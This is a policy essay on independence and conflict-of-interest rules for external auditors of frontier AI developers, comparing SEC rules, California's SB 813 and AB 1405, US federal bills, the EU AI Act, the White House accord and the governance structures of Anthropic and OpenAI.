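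**Assignment by a third party.** Siegel Singh also co-wrote the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), which proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by industry fees, that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Companies could therefore no longer shop for a lenient auditor, and a strict auditor would have no reason to fear losing a client.

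But the fee scheme would be voluntary. A developer that expected a strict auditor could stay out, or leave after a bad report, and the clearinghouse might then relax its standards to keep its members. Compulsory membership would prevent this but could make companies less cooperative. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it.

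Auditors also differ in expertise. Guidelines by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues list cybersecurity, mental health, privacy and physical safety among the subjects a proper evaluation may need to cover. The clearinghouse would therefore have to match auditors to models, and would need its own experts to do so.

Weil would instead require developers to buy insurance against the harm they cause. An insurer that assessed a dangerous developer too leniently would charge too little and then have to pay the claims. The insurer could hire the same specialists as an IVO, or pay an outside evaluator, who would answer to a client that loses money if the evaluation is wrong. It could also require safety fixes during the policy and reassess the developer after a major change, such as a new training run. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, which Weil thinks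 it could do without judging which models are safe.

The developer would still choose and pay its insurer, so this remedy relies on the insurer losing money if the developer's model causes harm. That incentive is limited to losses the insurer can pay. Suppose an insurer has $1 billion to lose, and a developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only $1 million. A safety measure that halved the risk would save society an expected $50 million a year and the insurer $500,000. If the measure cost $5 million, the insurer would have little financial reason to insist on it.

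Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks. Weil proposes that insurers disclose their risk assessments and face liability for false ones, and that public authorities monitor the risks that premiums leave out. Weil also suggests that all leading developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as US nuclear operators do, and argues that security and containment measures against ordinary losses would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. That is plausible, but insurers would still pay for too few of these measures if they ignored most of the benefit.

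Even the smaller risks may currently be hard to insure. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, but the head of one AI insurer said the largest developers want billions of dollars of cover, which doesn't exist, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock market listing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

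Insurers also lack data. When they began to cover cyberattacks, they didn't know how often attacks happened or what they cost, because most victims kept quiet, according to the Institute for Law & AI. With AI, many businesses also rely on the same few models, so one failure could produce claims from all of them at once, according to a study by the insurance economist Martin Eling described in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses, and can charge more when they are unsure. Those examples show that insurers will sell policies without past data, but not that they will price the risk correctly.

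Other versions seek more money for the extreme risks. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. Trout (2024) would have developers pay a government insurance programme a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power used. But to the extent that the fee depends on computing power, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one.

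In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) proposes a mutual insurer that would enforce standards on AI companies. The companies' own money would be at stake, so each would have a reason to worry about its rivals' carelessness. But a mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders, so the companies would own the body that audits them.

A government evaluator doesn't rely on contracts from the companies it audits. Thurnherr and colleagues add that public institutes can protect sensitive information and use classified material, for example to design tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They favour a larger role for public bodies where preventing the harm is especially important and both the companies and private evaluators have other incentives.

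Publicly funded institutes are expensive, and governments tend to be cautious with public money and slow to build expertise in new fields. Work done entirely inside an institute also does little to develop outside evaluators who could repeat its tests. Nor does public funding guarantee access to models. Unless a law requires the developer to hand over an unreleased model, a government evaluator has to stay on good enough terms with the company to be let back in.

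## The case for doing both, and the laws and bills that try

The simplest argument for using both kinds of rule is that each covers conflicts the other misses. Screening covers reviewers' own shares and hopes of future jobs, which pooled funding, assigned auditors, insurance and government evaluators don't address, but it misses conflicts that belong to the organisation as a whole.

Using only one kind of rule also lets a company move its favours to wherever the rule doesn't apply. Suppose a third party assigns an evaluator to company X and pays the evaluator from a pooled fund. X can no longer reward a lenient report with another contract, but it can offer the lead tester a job at three times the salary. That would probably cost X less than the $6 million a year it paid the invented evaluator in fees. If the law banned job offers and shareholdings but didn't cover contracts, X could offer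 the evaluator more work.

The two kinds of rule also help enforce each other. At a private evaluator, a manager usually reads the disclosure forms and takes conflicted people off the job. A manager who needs X's money to meet payroll has a reason to decide that an employee's X shares are too few to matter, especially if nobody else can do the work. Similarly, whoever runs a pooled fund decides which evaluator gets which company, so a fund officer with shares in X could undo much of the benefit of pooling.

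But a law can contain both kinds of rule and still be weak, because what the rules require matters more than having both kinds. A ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't limit how much of an evaluator's income comes from one client, and a duty to "manage" conflicts might mean little more than keeping a list of them. Both kinds together could also fail to address the evaluator's reliance on the company for access to its models.

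### How US financial audit combines them

Publicly traded US companies choose and pay the accountants who audit them, much as AI developers do with evaluators. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, limits the resulting conflicts through its Rule 2-01. The rule's general test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could be objective and impartial. Specific bans apply to the audit firm, to certain people in it, or to both.

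The firm can't invest in its client or accept a fee that depends on the result. It also can't sell the client certain other services, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial information systems. A firm that sold these services would be checking its own work or acting as part of the client's management.

The rules for individuals set time limits as well as financial restrictions. The lead partner on an audit must step down after five years and stay off it for another five. An accountant who joins the audit firm from a client can't work on the audit of any period when they worked there. The firm loses its independence if a member of the audit team becomes, say, the client's chief financial officer within about a year of working on the audit.

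Rule 2-01 also imputes some people's shareholdings to the whole firm. It does this for "covered persons", who include:

- the audit team;
- the people who supervise the team or set its pay;
- partners and managers who have done at least ten hours of other work for the client;
- the other partners in the lead partner's office.

Under SEC rules, an audit firm isn't independent if anyone who could plausibly affect the audit, or their spouse or dependant, owns a single share in the client. A partner in a distant office who has nothing to do with the client can own some shares. The ban covered every partner in the firm until the SEC narrowed it in 2000. AI auditing may need a similar compromise, since so many experts in the field own shares in developers.

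The SEC excuses the firm if the covered person didn't know about the problem, the firm or that person fixed it promptly, and the firm had a proper system for catching such problems. A firm without that system can lose its independence over one person's honest mistake, so its managers have a strong reason to screen staff properly.

Under Rule 2-01, the invented evaluator's employee who owns X shares would disqualify the whole evaluator if they worked on the audit, but probably not if they were a junior tester on another project. Getting 60% of its income from X wouldn't put the evaluator over any specific limit, because the rule has no numerical cap on fee dependence. The SEC would have to rely on the general test.

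The client also still pays the auditor, but US law requires a committee of the client's board, whose members must be independent of management, to hire the auditor and approve its other services. The board committees in the White House accord could do the same for AI audits if the companies gave them the power to hire and dismiss the auditor. Financial auditors also have their own regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects their work and can punish them.

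### The terms proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues propose much of this design for auditing AI companies. They call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people moving between industry and audit jobs in either direction. For the audit organisation, they recommend standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and exploring payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

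Standard terms matter because developers now give outside evaluators access under individually negotiated contracts, which the public rarely sees. Developers can also strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. A company that negotiates separately with several evaluators can hire whichever one accepts the narrowest terms. Requiring the same terms for all evaluators would remove that option, although the company could still choose the most lenient evaluator.

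The proposal would also let auditors choose their own measures and criteria, instead of confirming that a company passed tests it had picked, and widen the scope if they found something unexpected. The company would get a formal chance to correct factual errors. Its board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public might see only a summary or a redacted version.

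Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, to catch lenient auditors. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund separate studies of how good the audits are. If most of that money came from AI companies, the people doing the studies would have the same conflict of interest as the auditors.

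The proposal is least definite about payment. It would require disclosure, standard terms and cooling-off periods, but it only calls for urgent exploration of alternatives to the auditee-pays model. That is reasonable, since the field has hardly tried the alternatives, but it would leave the evaluator's 60% dependence on X in place for now.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They know the practical problems well, and their employers could gain from a larger market for private audits. The paper notes that only its lead author, Miles Brundage, should be assumed to endorse all of its claims.

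### California's SB 813: rules for the organisation

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 covers independent verification organisations (IVOs), and its rules are mostly about the organisation itself. AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors and contains most of the rules about individuals.

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs, according to the text on GovBuddy. The criteria include a rule that an auditee can pay its IVO at market rates but not by results. The agency must consider whether the IVO identifies and manages its conflicts, ensures that financial relationships don't affect its judgment, reaches its conclusions free from the auditee's control, and has no "operational or management dependence" on the auditee.

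That last phrase doesn't mention financial dependence. The hypothetical evaluator could truthfully say that X doesn't run it, pays the market rate and offers no bonus for a pass, even though X supplies 60% of its income. The agency could still object that such a large client was bound to affect the evaluator's judgment, but SB 813 sets no threshold or test for deciding this.

Other criteria are just as vague. A market rate will be hard to establish while only a few companies buy these assessments. Independence can rest on contracts and conflict-of-interest policies "as appropriate", which could mean a strict ban on employees' shareholdings or a brief statement of good intentions. An evaluator that wants to become an IVO can't yet tell whether it has to find more clients or just write a policy. One advantage of the vagueness is that the agency can tighten the criteria as it learns, without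 needing a new law.

SB 813 requires the agency to set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how the systems work and may correct each other's claims about what is technically possible. But their employers share an interest in auditors who aren't too strict, and SB 813 has no conflict-of-interest rule for working group members. The engineers could therefore end up helping to write the independence rules for their own employers' auditors.

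A designated IVO must report annually any change in its governance policies or funding that bears on its independence. An evaluator whose share of funding from X rose from 30% to 60% would have to report the increase. One that had always received 60% of its funding from X might have nothing to report, although the agency could ask about that funding in the original application.

The agency can suspend or end a designation if a conflict impairs the IVO's independence. How strongly this deters conflicts depends on the designation's value, and SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system against a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case. A company that expects lawsuits might buy an audit for that reason, and would prefer one with favourable findings.

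### California's AB 1405: rules for auditors and their staff

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency, according to the law's text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An audit is covered if it checks the controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law. California already requires large developers of advanced models to follow their own published safety frameworks, so an audit of whether a company does so would probably be covered, but a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon might not be.

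At the organisational level, AB 1405 forbids an audit if the auditor has any interest or relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such an interest by itself. The words "by itself" leave room to argue that 60% of an evaluator's income is more than ordinary pay, but the bill again sets no threshold.

An auditor also can't evaluate its own work, which includes any system, process, control or assessment that it materially designed or operated for the auditee. An AI evaluator that designed a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities would probably have to refuse a later audit of those tests, and only a few organisations have the skill to do either job.

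The ban isn't always easy to apply. AB 1405 calls for auditors to describe, where appropriate, measures that would fix each problem they find. If the company follows the advice, next year's audit will cover changes the auditor suggested. A general recommendation to improve security is probably allowed, but a detailed design for a new monitoring system could count as the auditor's own work.

The rules for individuals bar the auditor from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the auditee and had material responsibility for, or took a material part in, the subject of the audit. Someone who left the auditee's sales department last month could therefore help to audit its safety controls, but its former head of safety would have to wait a year after leaving. Nobody working on an audit may look for, negotiate or accept a job with the auditee.

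The legislature weakened these two rules as the bill progressed. According to the summaries of earlier versions that CalMatters reproduces, an auditor had to wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the auditee. A later version also barred an auditor from auditing any company that had employed it in the previous 12 months. The enacted law bans people from taking a job with the auditee only while they are working on the audit. The wait after leaving the auditee now applies only to people who worked on the subject under review.

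The change to the rule on later jobs is the more serious of the two. A lead auditor can finish work on X on Friday and apply for a job there on Monday. An auditor who hopes for that job has a reason to be lenient, even if they never mention it during the audit. The original 12-month wait would have delayed the reward and made it less certain, but wouldn't have removed it. It would also have made auditing less attractive to people who might want to go back to a developer, which could have shrunk an already small pool of recruits.

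AB 1405 doesn't mention shares, but its general ban would cover an evaluator that owned part of X, and also a self-employed auditor with a large holding in X. It is less clear whether the ban would apply if one of an evaluator's 20 employees owned X shares, because AB 1405 doesn't list the people whose interests count as the firm's. The agency can adopt further professional standards on independence, so it could add such a list, or a cap on fee dependence.

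Licensed accountants and accounting firms are exempt from nearly all of this. The state treats them as meeting AB 1405's independence rules if they follow their profession's standards, chiefly the California Accountancy Act and the code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. This makes some sense because accountants already have detailed rules on shareholdings, family ties and fees, and a second set would often repeat them.

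But the exemption also covers any independence standards the agency adopts later. If the agency capped fee dependence on any one client at 15%, a non-profit specialist in AI testing would have to obey the cap, while a large accounting firm would not unless its own profession's standards had a similar limit. Exempting the accounting firm from the cap might rarely matter, since it is less likely to depend on one client. Exempting it from a new rule against auditors joining a company within a year of auditing it would matter, because big firms' employees often move to clients.

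Enforcement also differs. The agency can remove an ordinary auditor from the register, after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal, and can refer the case to the state's attorney general. If it finds that an accountant has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures.

AB 1405 also protects an auditor's employees if they report violations, and lets anyone report misconduct to the agency. This could be one of its more useful provisions, because the staff who wrote the first draft may be the only people who know that a manager softened a report. The protection wouldn't cover someone at the developer who gave information to the auditor.

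An IVO that conducts covered audits will have to obey both laws. Together they ban payment that depends on the audit's results and the most obvious personal ties, but the audited company can still choose its auditor and provide most of the auditor's income. The six companies in the White House accord are due to hire their auditors by the end of 2026, a year before the deadline for SB 813's criteria and two years before registration becomes mandatory.

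### The federal FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The July text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require compliance audits for large developers. The very largest would also face continuous assessment by an IVO.

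Section 4(c) would require some developers to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they follow their own published safety framework. It applies to developers of the most advanced models if, over three years, they had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A developer couldn't hire an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other. It could pay the auditor, but the payment couldn't depend on the result.

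Section 4(c) requires only disclosure for the people doing the audit. The report must name them, list any conflicts of interest they have and explain how the auditor manages conflicts. An audit firm that owned shares in X couldn't audit X, but its lead auditor could apparently own X shares as long as the report disclosed them. Rule 2-01 is much stricter and would disqualify the firm if its lead auditor owned X shares.

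Readers of that disclosure might not be able to do much with it. Suppose an audit clears a developer and notes that two of the nine auditors own shares in it. An outsider without access to the evidence can't tell whether those two changed the finding. The disclosure would be more useful to the government, which could ask for the report and question the developer about its choice of auditor.

Section 5 would require developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over three years to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safety practices are adequate, which is a harder question than whether the developer follows its own framework. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs and write most of the independence rules within 180 days. The rules must require IVOs to report where their money comes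 from and to check their own staff and leaders for ties to the AI industry.

Congress would therefore require rules at both levels but let a regulator decide how strict they are. Its main instruction to the regulator is hard to apply. To get a licence, an IVO must show "its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". This is broader than independence from the auditee, and could cover an evaluator that owns shares in the auditee's rival. But the developer retains the IVO and presumably pays it, so an IVO might get its whole income from the industry it must be independent of. Almost nobody could qualify if the regulator read the test strictly, but a loose reading would add little.

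Section 5 has no rule on fees, not even section 4(c)'s ban on payment that depends on the result, although the Under Secretary could add one. It also lets a developer switch to another licensed IVO after a harsh report, and Weil worries about the pressure this creates.

The bill does more about the other ways a company can influence its checker. The developer would have to give the IVO prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each day it refused. Neither a funding rule nor a rule about reviewers' shares would achieve that. The IVO would decide how often to report, but at least once every six months. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't see the final version first and negotiate over it.

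The independent verification organisation (IVO) could hire specialists for part of an assessment, but they would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest requirements. Otherwise, an IVO whose own staff had no conflicts could give the most sensitive tests to a subcontractor that worked for the developer.

### What would stop an IVO from being lenient

The FRONTIER Act's main deterrent to leniency by IVOs is the loss of their licence. The regulations would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified didn't meet the required level of safety. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer had failed to carry out, which would give it a reason to record problems in writing.

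Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the IVO model, praised this design when the bill appeared. But the threat works only if someone discovers that a report was too lenient. A dangerous model may cause no harm for years, and a lenient report on it would look the same as an accurate report on a safe one.

The invented evaluator shows how likely discovery would need to be. A harsh report on X cost it an expected $1.2 million a year in lost fees. Losing its licence would cost it all $10 million of its income, if all its work needed a licence. A lenient report would have to raise the chance of revocation by 12 percentage points before leniency became the more expensive choice. (This counts one year's income on each side and ignores the evaluator's conscience and reputation.)

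The bill would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. Frequent checks by a different IVO could make a 12-point increase realistic. That increase would be much harder to reach if the Under Secretary used the power only after an incident. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would also report each year on how independent the IVOs are and what threatens their independence. That might reveal a drift towards lenient IVOs across the market, even if nobody could prove that a particular IVO's report was wrong.

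Lawsuits would add little pressure. An IVO would be immune from claims over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed, unless the claimant proved with clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Without this immunity, one lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt any evaluator, and few would accept the work. But with it, a careless IVO would risk only its licence and reputation, whereas the insurers in Weil's alternative would risk their own money.

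### The revised bill and the states

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, which still relies on IVOs. The full text had not been released ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July terms on independence may therefore change. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor of the new version, although Trahan says the two are still talking.

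The July bill would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in several areas, including third-party audits. The announced revision would allow state laws that are more protective than the federal one. A state could then require every developer to use an auditor that met a cap on fee dependence, even if Congress never agreed on one.

The drawback is that auditors might face different independence rules in different states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, wants a single national standard. In May it asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, arguing in part that the bill would fragment regulation, but the governor signed it. An evaluator with 20 staff could have considerable trouble following several sets of rules. The simplest solution would be to follow the strictest set everywhere,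 so a strict rule in one large state could influence the whole market.

### Private verifiers or government evaluators

Two other proposals in Congress differ over who should carry out evaluations. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues explain that developers of advanced models would need government approval before release, and that IVOs would carry out the assessments.

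This would make independence rules more important than under the FRONTIER Act. When a release depends on approval, a favourable assessment can be worth billions of dollars to the developer, and a delay of a few months can make it lose its lead over a rival. The developer would have more reason to look for a lenient IVO and to offer good jobs to the people who work there.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would no longer choose their evaluators. If the evaluators were federal employees, Section 208, an existing ethics law, would also cover their shares and job negotiations, so the draft would address conflicts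 of interest at both the organisational and individual levels.

Evaluators who work inside a company every day may still come to share its views. The plan is also slow. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months, and developers might release several more generations of models by then.

### The EU's rules for outside checkers

Article 31 of the EU's AI Act also combines the two levels. It governs notified bodies, the organisations that check certain high-risk AI systems, such as some biometric ones, before a company can sell them. A notified body must be independent of the company whose system it assesses and of that company's competitors. Covering competitors is useful because a finding against one company can enrich its rivals.

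Article 31 applies some of the same limits to individuals. The body's senior managers and assessment staff can't be directly involved in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI systems, or represent anyone who is. Neither they nor the body may do other work that conflicts with their independence, particularly consultancy. But the company being assessed can usually choose its notified body and pays for the work, so lenient bodies could still attract more clients.

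Notified bodies don't assess general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. For the models that pose the greatest risks, the EU relies on its AI Office, with advice from the scientific panel, and on a voluntary Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the Code's chapter on safety agree to have independent outside evaluators test these models. The exceptions include models similar to one already known to be safe enough, and cases where the company has searched and can't find a qualified evaluator.

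The Code treats evaluators as independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and are free from its control in reaching conclusions. SB 813 uses very similar language but leaves out the word "financial". The invented evaluator would struggle to meet the Code's definition. Enforcing that definition strictly could also exclude many of the specialists developers now hire, and the company could then claim that nobody qualified was available. The Code would work better if a fund or public body paid evaluators, because qualified specialists would then not have to depend on the developer.

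### How the terms compare

| Instrument | Legal status | Reviewer-level rules | Institution-level rules | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 2-01 | In force for financial audits | Bans on shares and some jobs; rotation of lead partners | No investment in the client, result-dependent fees or certain extra services; covered persons' shares count against the firm | The client |
| Terms proposed by Brundage and colleagues | Proposal | Disclosure; cooling-off periods in both directions | Standard terms of engagement; accreditation | The auditee, until better models exist |
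| California SB 813 | Enacted; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | None for named staff; the IVO must manage conflicts | No result-dependent pay; freedom from the auditee's control | The auditee may pay at market rates |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | No job-seeking during the audit; 12-month wait for staff who worked on the subject | No impairing interests; no review of own work; accountants follow their own standards | The auditee may pay reasonable compensation |
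| FRONTIER Act, section 4(c) | Bill, July 2026 text; under revision | Disclosure of audit staff's conflicts | No financial interest either way; no result-dependent pay | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act, section 5 | Bill, July 2026 text; under revision | Left to regulation, including checks on staff and leaders | Independence from the AI industry; reports on funding; guaranteed access | The developer hires; no rule on fees |
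| EU AI Act, Article 31 | Law | Managers and assessors can't help to develop or market high-risk systems | Independence from the company and its competitors; no conflicting consultancy | The company being assessed |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | The independence test also applies to individual evaluators | No financial, operational or management dependence | Usually the developer |

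## What AI companies and evaluators have adopted or proposed

California won't require AI auditors to register until 2029, and Congress hasn't passed any of its bills. In the meantime, most outside checks on American AI companies follow rules the companies and evaluators wrote for themselves.

### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed in September 2026 has four layers. First, each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) and stops them from breaking into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

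The external auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what these are intended to do, so an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls were working as planned.

The four commitments don't define "independent" for either the auditor or the committee. They also set no rules for individuals, such as limits on an auditor's shares, past jobs or job negotiations, and they don't cap how much of an auditor's income can come from the company it audits. Company X could hire the hypothetical evaluator that gets 60% of its income from X and call it independent.

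The accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so they may end up defining independence for their own auditors.

Stock exchange rules offer one possible definition of independence for the board committee. Nasdaq generally doesn't count a director as independent if the company has employed them in the past three years, or has paid them more than $120,000 beyond board fees in any 12 months of that period. But owning shares doesn't by itself disqualify a director. That makes sense for a committee that protects shareholders, because a director with shares has a reason to look for fraud, but on a safety committee the same shares give the director a reason to approve a profitable model.

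The companies agreed on deadlines when they met the government's AI task force on 3 December. By the end of the month, each has to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. The minimum internal standards for those controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before there are any standards to audit against. The commitment on the board committee is weaker, since the companies only "will aim to" have it meet by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

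Companies have promised to meet these dates but are not legally required to. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, later suggested a larger role for the government, in which auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Auditors would then have to consider that officials might find something a lenient report had left out.

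Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, but didn't say who might sit on it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That board would need conflict-of-interest rules that also cover the people who appoint it. In 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman together gave $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump.

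### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic had a more detailed structure years before the accord. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five outsiders, helps choose the company's board but doesn't test models or approve releases. The trust is meant to give most directors a reason to consider the public as well as the shareholders, because directors who answer only to shareholders might put profit first.

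The main reviewer-level rule, stated in Anthropic's 2023 description *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, is that the trust's trustees must be "financially disinterested". The trust holds one special share that lets it elect and remove directors. The share pays no dividends and the trustees can't sell it, so they earn nothing from it if Anthropic's value rises.

The rule applies to trustees, and Anthropic's description doesn't extend it to the directors they elect. The same document notes that companies often pay directors in shares to align their interests with shareholders' interests. A trustee with no stake in Anthropic could therefore elect a director with a large one.

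The requirement that trustees be financially disinterested may also not cover their employers' interests. Two of the first five trustees ran global health charities, and one of them, Neil Buddy Shah, now chairs the trust. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give 80% of their personal wealth to charity, so a trustee who runs a charity could hope for a very large donation to it. There is no evidence that this has influenced any trustee. However, US law on federal advisers would count an employer's financial interest in the matter, and Anthropic's public description of the trust includes no similar rule.

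Trustees can have conflicts of interest that don't involve money. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises governments, left the trust in December 2023. Anthropic said he wanted to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work.

At the institutional level, the most important rules are about appointments. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees now elect their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by two of the lawyers who designed the trust and a Yale law professor who worked with them, explains the limits on this independence. Trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views. Trustees also serve one-year terms. This lets the others replace a trustee who does little, but a trustee who has just opposed the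 chief executive may soon need re-election by colleagues who must consider the chief executive's views.

The trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate for their work. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. The trustees have more access than most outside evaluators, although the company initially decides what to withhold.

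### How the share offering changed the trust's position

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. The new structure lets the trust elect a majority of the board, but the founders have a say over the deciding seat.

Even before the filing, directors elected by the trust did not hold a majority of the filled board seats. The trust could elect four of the seven directors, but one of those four seats was vacant in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. If the six split evenly, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break the tie.

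Under the new structure, the trust elects three directors and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The trust can therefore fill three of the seven seats without the founders' consent, one short of a majority.

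Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations. But a "controlled company" is exempt, and Anthropic counts as one because of the trust's power over the board. Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trust's power is supposed to protect the board from people with a financial interest in the company, but it also allows one of them to sit on this committee. Amodei holds about 241 million shares, including some options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

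This matters most if the trust ever wants to replace the chief executive. It can't do so directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, so it would have to elect directors who would vote for the change. If the three shareholder-elected directors supported the chief executive, the trust's three directors would need the seventh director's vote, and the founders could have blocked the trust's preferred candidate for that seat.

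The founders also have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a company they own together, so they can decide who fills the three shareholder seats, whatever public investors want. This protects Anthropic's safety mission from public investors who might push for faster growth, but it does little to protect the mission if the founders themselves stop supporting it.

Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the company's trust, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. From the beginning, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority was to grow over time. Morley and colleagues describe this as a failsafe for shareholders. The agreement that governs the trust isn't public, according to loops, who thinks it probably contains the procedure for dissolving the trust. Outsiders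 therefore can't easily judge how secure the trustees are.

Reports also differ on how much power the trust has. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls the trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions. In Anthropic's 2023 description, the trust received only advance notice of certain major actions. With notice, the trustees can object or start replacing directors, but they would need a veto to stop a decision the same day.

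The structure limits the influence of two big investors, Google and Amazon, because their class of shares generally carries no votes. Google therefore has no ordinary shareholder vote over one of its main competitors. The trust will become more powerful when enough of the founders leave and their special voting share disappears.

Expertise is a separate problem. The trust's newest member is Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, according to an October report (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The trust looks to thezvi like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees with no ties to the industry may need help to recognise a dangerous decision, and much of that help would have to come from Anthropic.

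Anthropic could probably provide the board committee that the accord requires easily. It already has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both of them, and its trustees own no shares in Anthropic. The accord doesn't require that degree of independence.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

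OpenAI's equivalent is a committee of directors, created in May 2024. Its first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, who would have been reviewing decisions made under his own leadership. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

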